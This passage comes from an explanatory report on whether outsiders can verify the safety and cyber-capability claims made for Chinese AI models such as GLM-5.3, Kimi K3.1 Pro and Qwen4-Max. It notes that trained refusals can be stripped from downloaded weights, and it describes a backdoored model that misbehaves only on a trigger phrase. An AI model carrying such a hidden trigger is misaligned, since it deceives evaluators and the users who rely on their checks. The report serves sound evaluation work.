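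Z.ai also temporarily withheld the weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese developer had publicly done this before. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove them with further training.

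### What outsiders can check about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot instead tried to make the model itself worse at hacking. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed security-related material from two stages of training while keeping general programming tasks. It did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

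Moonshot published a comparison of its model trained with and without the security material, which few developers have done. In its internal test, models must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this drop more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests, since the released model is still far better at such tasks than Kimi K3. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but an attacker would still succeed about four times in five.

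With the weights, outsiders can test some parts of Moonshot's account. Others depend on things that Moonshot has kept.

| Moonshot's claim | Can outsiders check it from the weights? | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The released model solves 81% of the internal hacking tasks | Partly: they can run similar tests of their own | Moonshot's tasks and scoring rules |
| The model kept its general programming skills | Yes, by testing it against other models | Nothing for its present skills; the other version, to see whether it lost any |
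| The other version solved 90.5% | No | That version's weights |
| Moonshot removed security material at two stages | No | The training data and records |
| The removal caused the difference | No | Both versions, and proof that nothing else differed between them |
| The model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months | Partly | Access to those models with their safeguards off |

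A researcher could look for indirect signs of the removal, for example by asking the model about well-known security techniques. Gaps in its knowledge would fit Moonshot's account but could have other causes. A more useful test, which Moonshot did not report, would be to use the weights to retrain the model on security material and see how quickly the missing skill returns. If the skill returned within an afternoon, the removal would give little protection against a competent attacker, even if Moonshot had described it honestly.

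One reason to believe the parts that nobody can check is that a company inventing a safety story would probably have invented a bigger effect than 9.5 points. But Moonshot had more than one motive for the announcement. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. Moonshot was about to publish its model's weights worldwide, so it had good reason to play down the model's hacking skills.

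The claim about closed models has since had an outside test. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Because Mythos 5 dates from June and was no longer Anthropic's most capable model, the result supports Moonshot's claim that it did not push the frontier forward. The result casts some doubt on the claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models a few months old, although other closed models from the summer might still beat it.

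Testers who have a model's weights could still miss some problems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint congressional report in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report is hardly neutral, since it also recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open models, but the technical worry is reasonable. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when it meets a particular phrase, and a tester who never typed the phrase would see nothing wrong. An American developer could do the same, and outsiders don't have the weights of most American models. Training records would help in both cases, but no Chinese developer has publicly offered an outside evaluator the employee-like access that METR has at Anthropic.

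### Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max

Alibaba became known among researchers for its open Qwen models, which METR and others have tested freely. It launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba says the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Outsiders can test that claim only through the access Alibaba sells or grants, which for most of them means a limited public interface. The two governments' testers faced a similar limit with Kimi K3, but Moonshot was due to release the weights within days, whereas Alibaba has given outsiders no date for a similar release.

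Meta put itself in much the same position when it closed its leading models in April, though it named several outside testers for Muse Spark. The Future of Life Institute had found no sign of outside testing at Alibaba by June, five months before Qwen4-Max came out. Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, and the Chinese commitments it did sign don't ask it to use outside evaluators, so it would be wrong to call this a refusal. If Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max to the Chinese public, the regulator should have an assessment of the model on file, and Chinese universities or security firms may have tested it, as they did GLM-5.3. Outsiders can test an open model themselves, but Qwen4-Max is closed, so they need Alibaba to invite them to test it or at least to say who already has.
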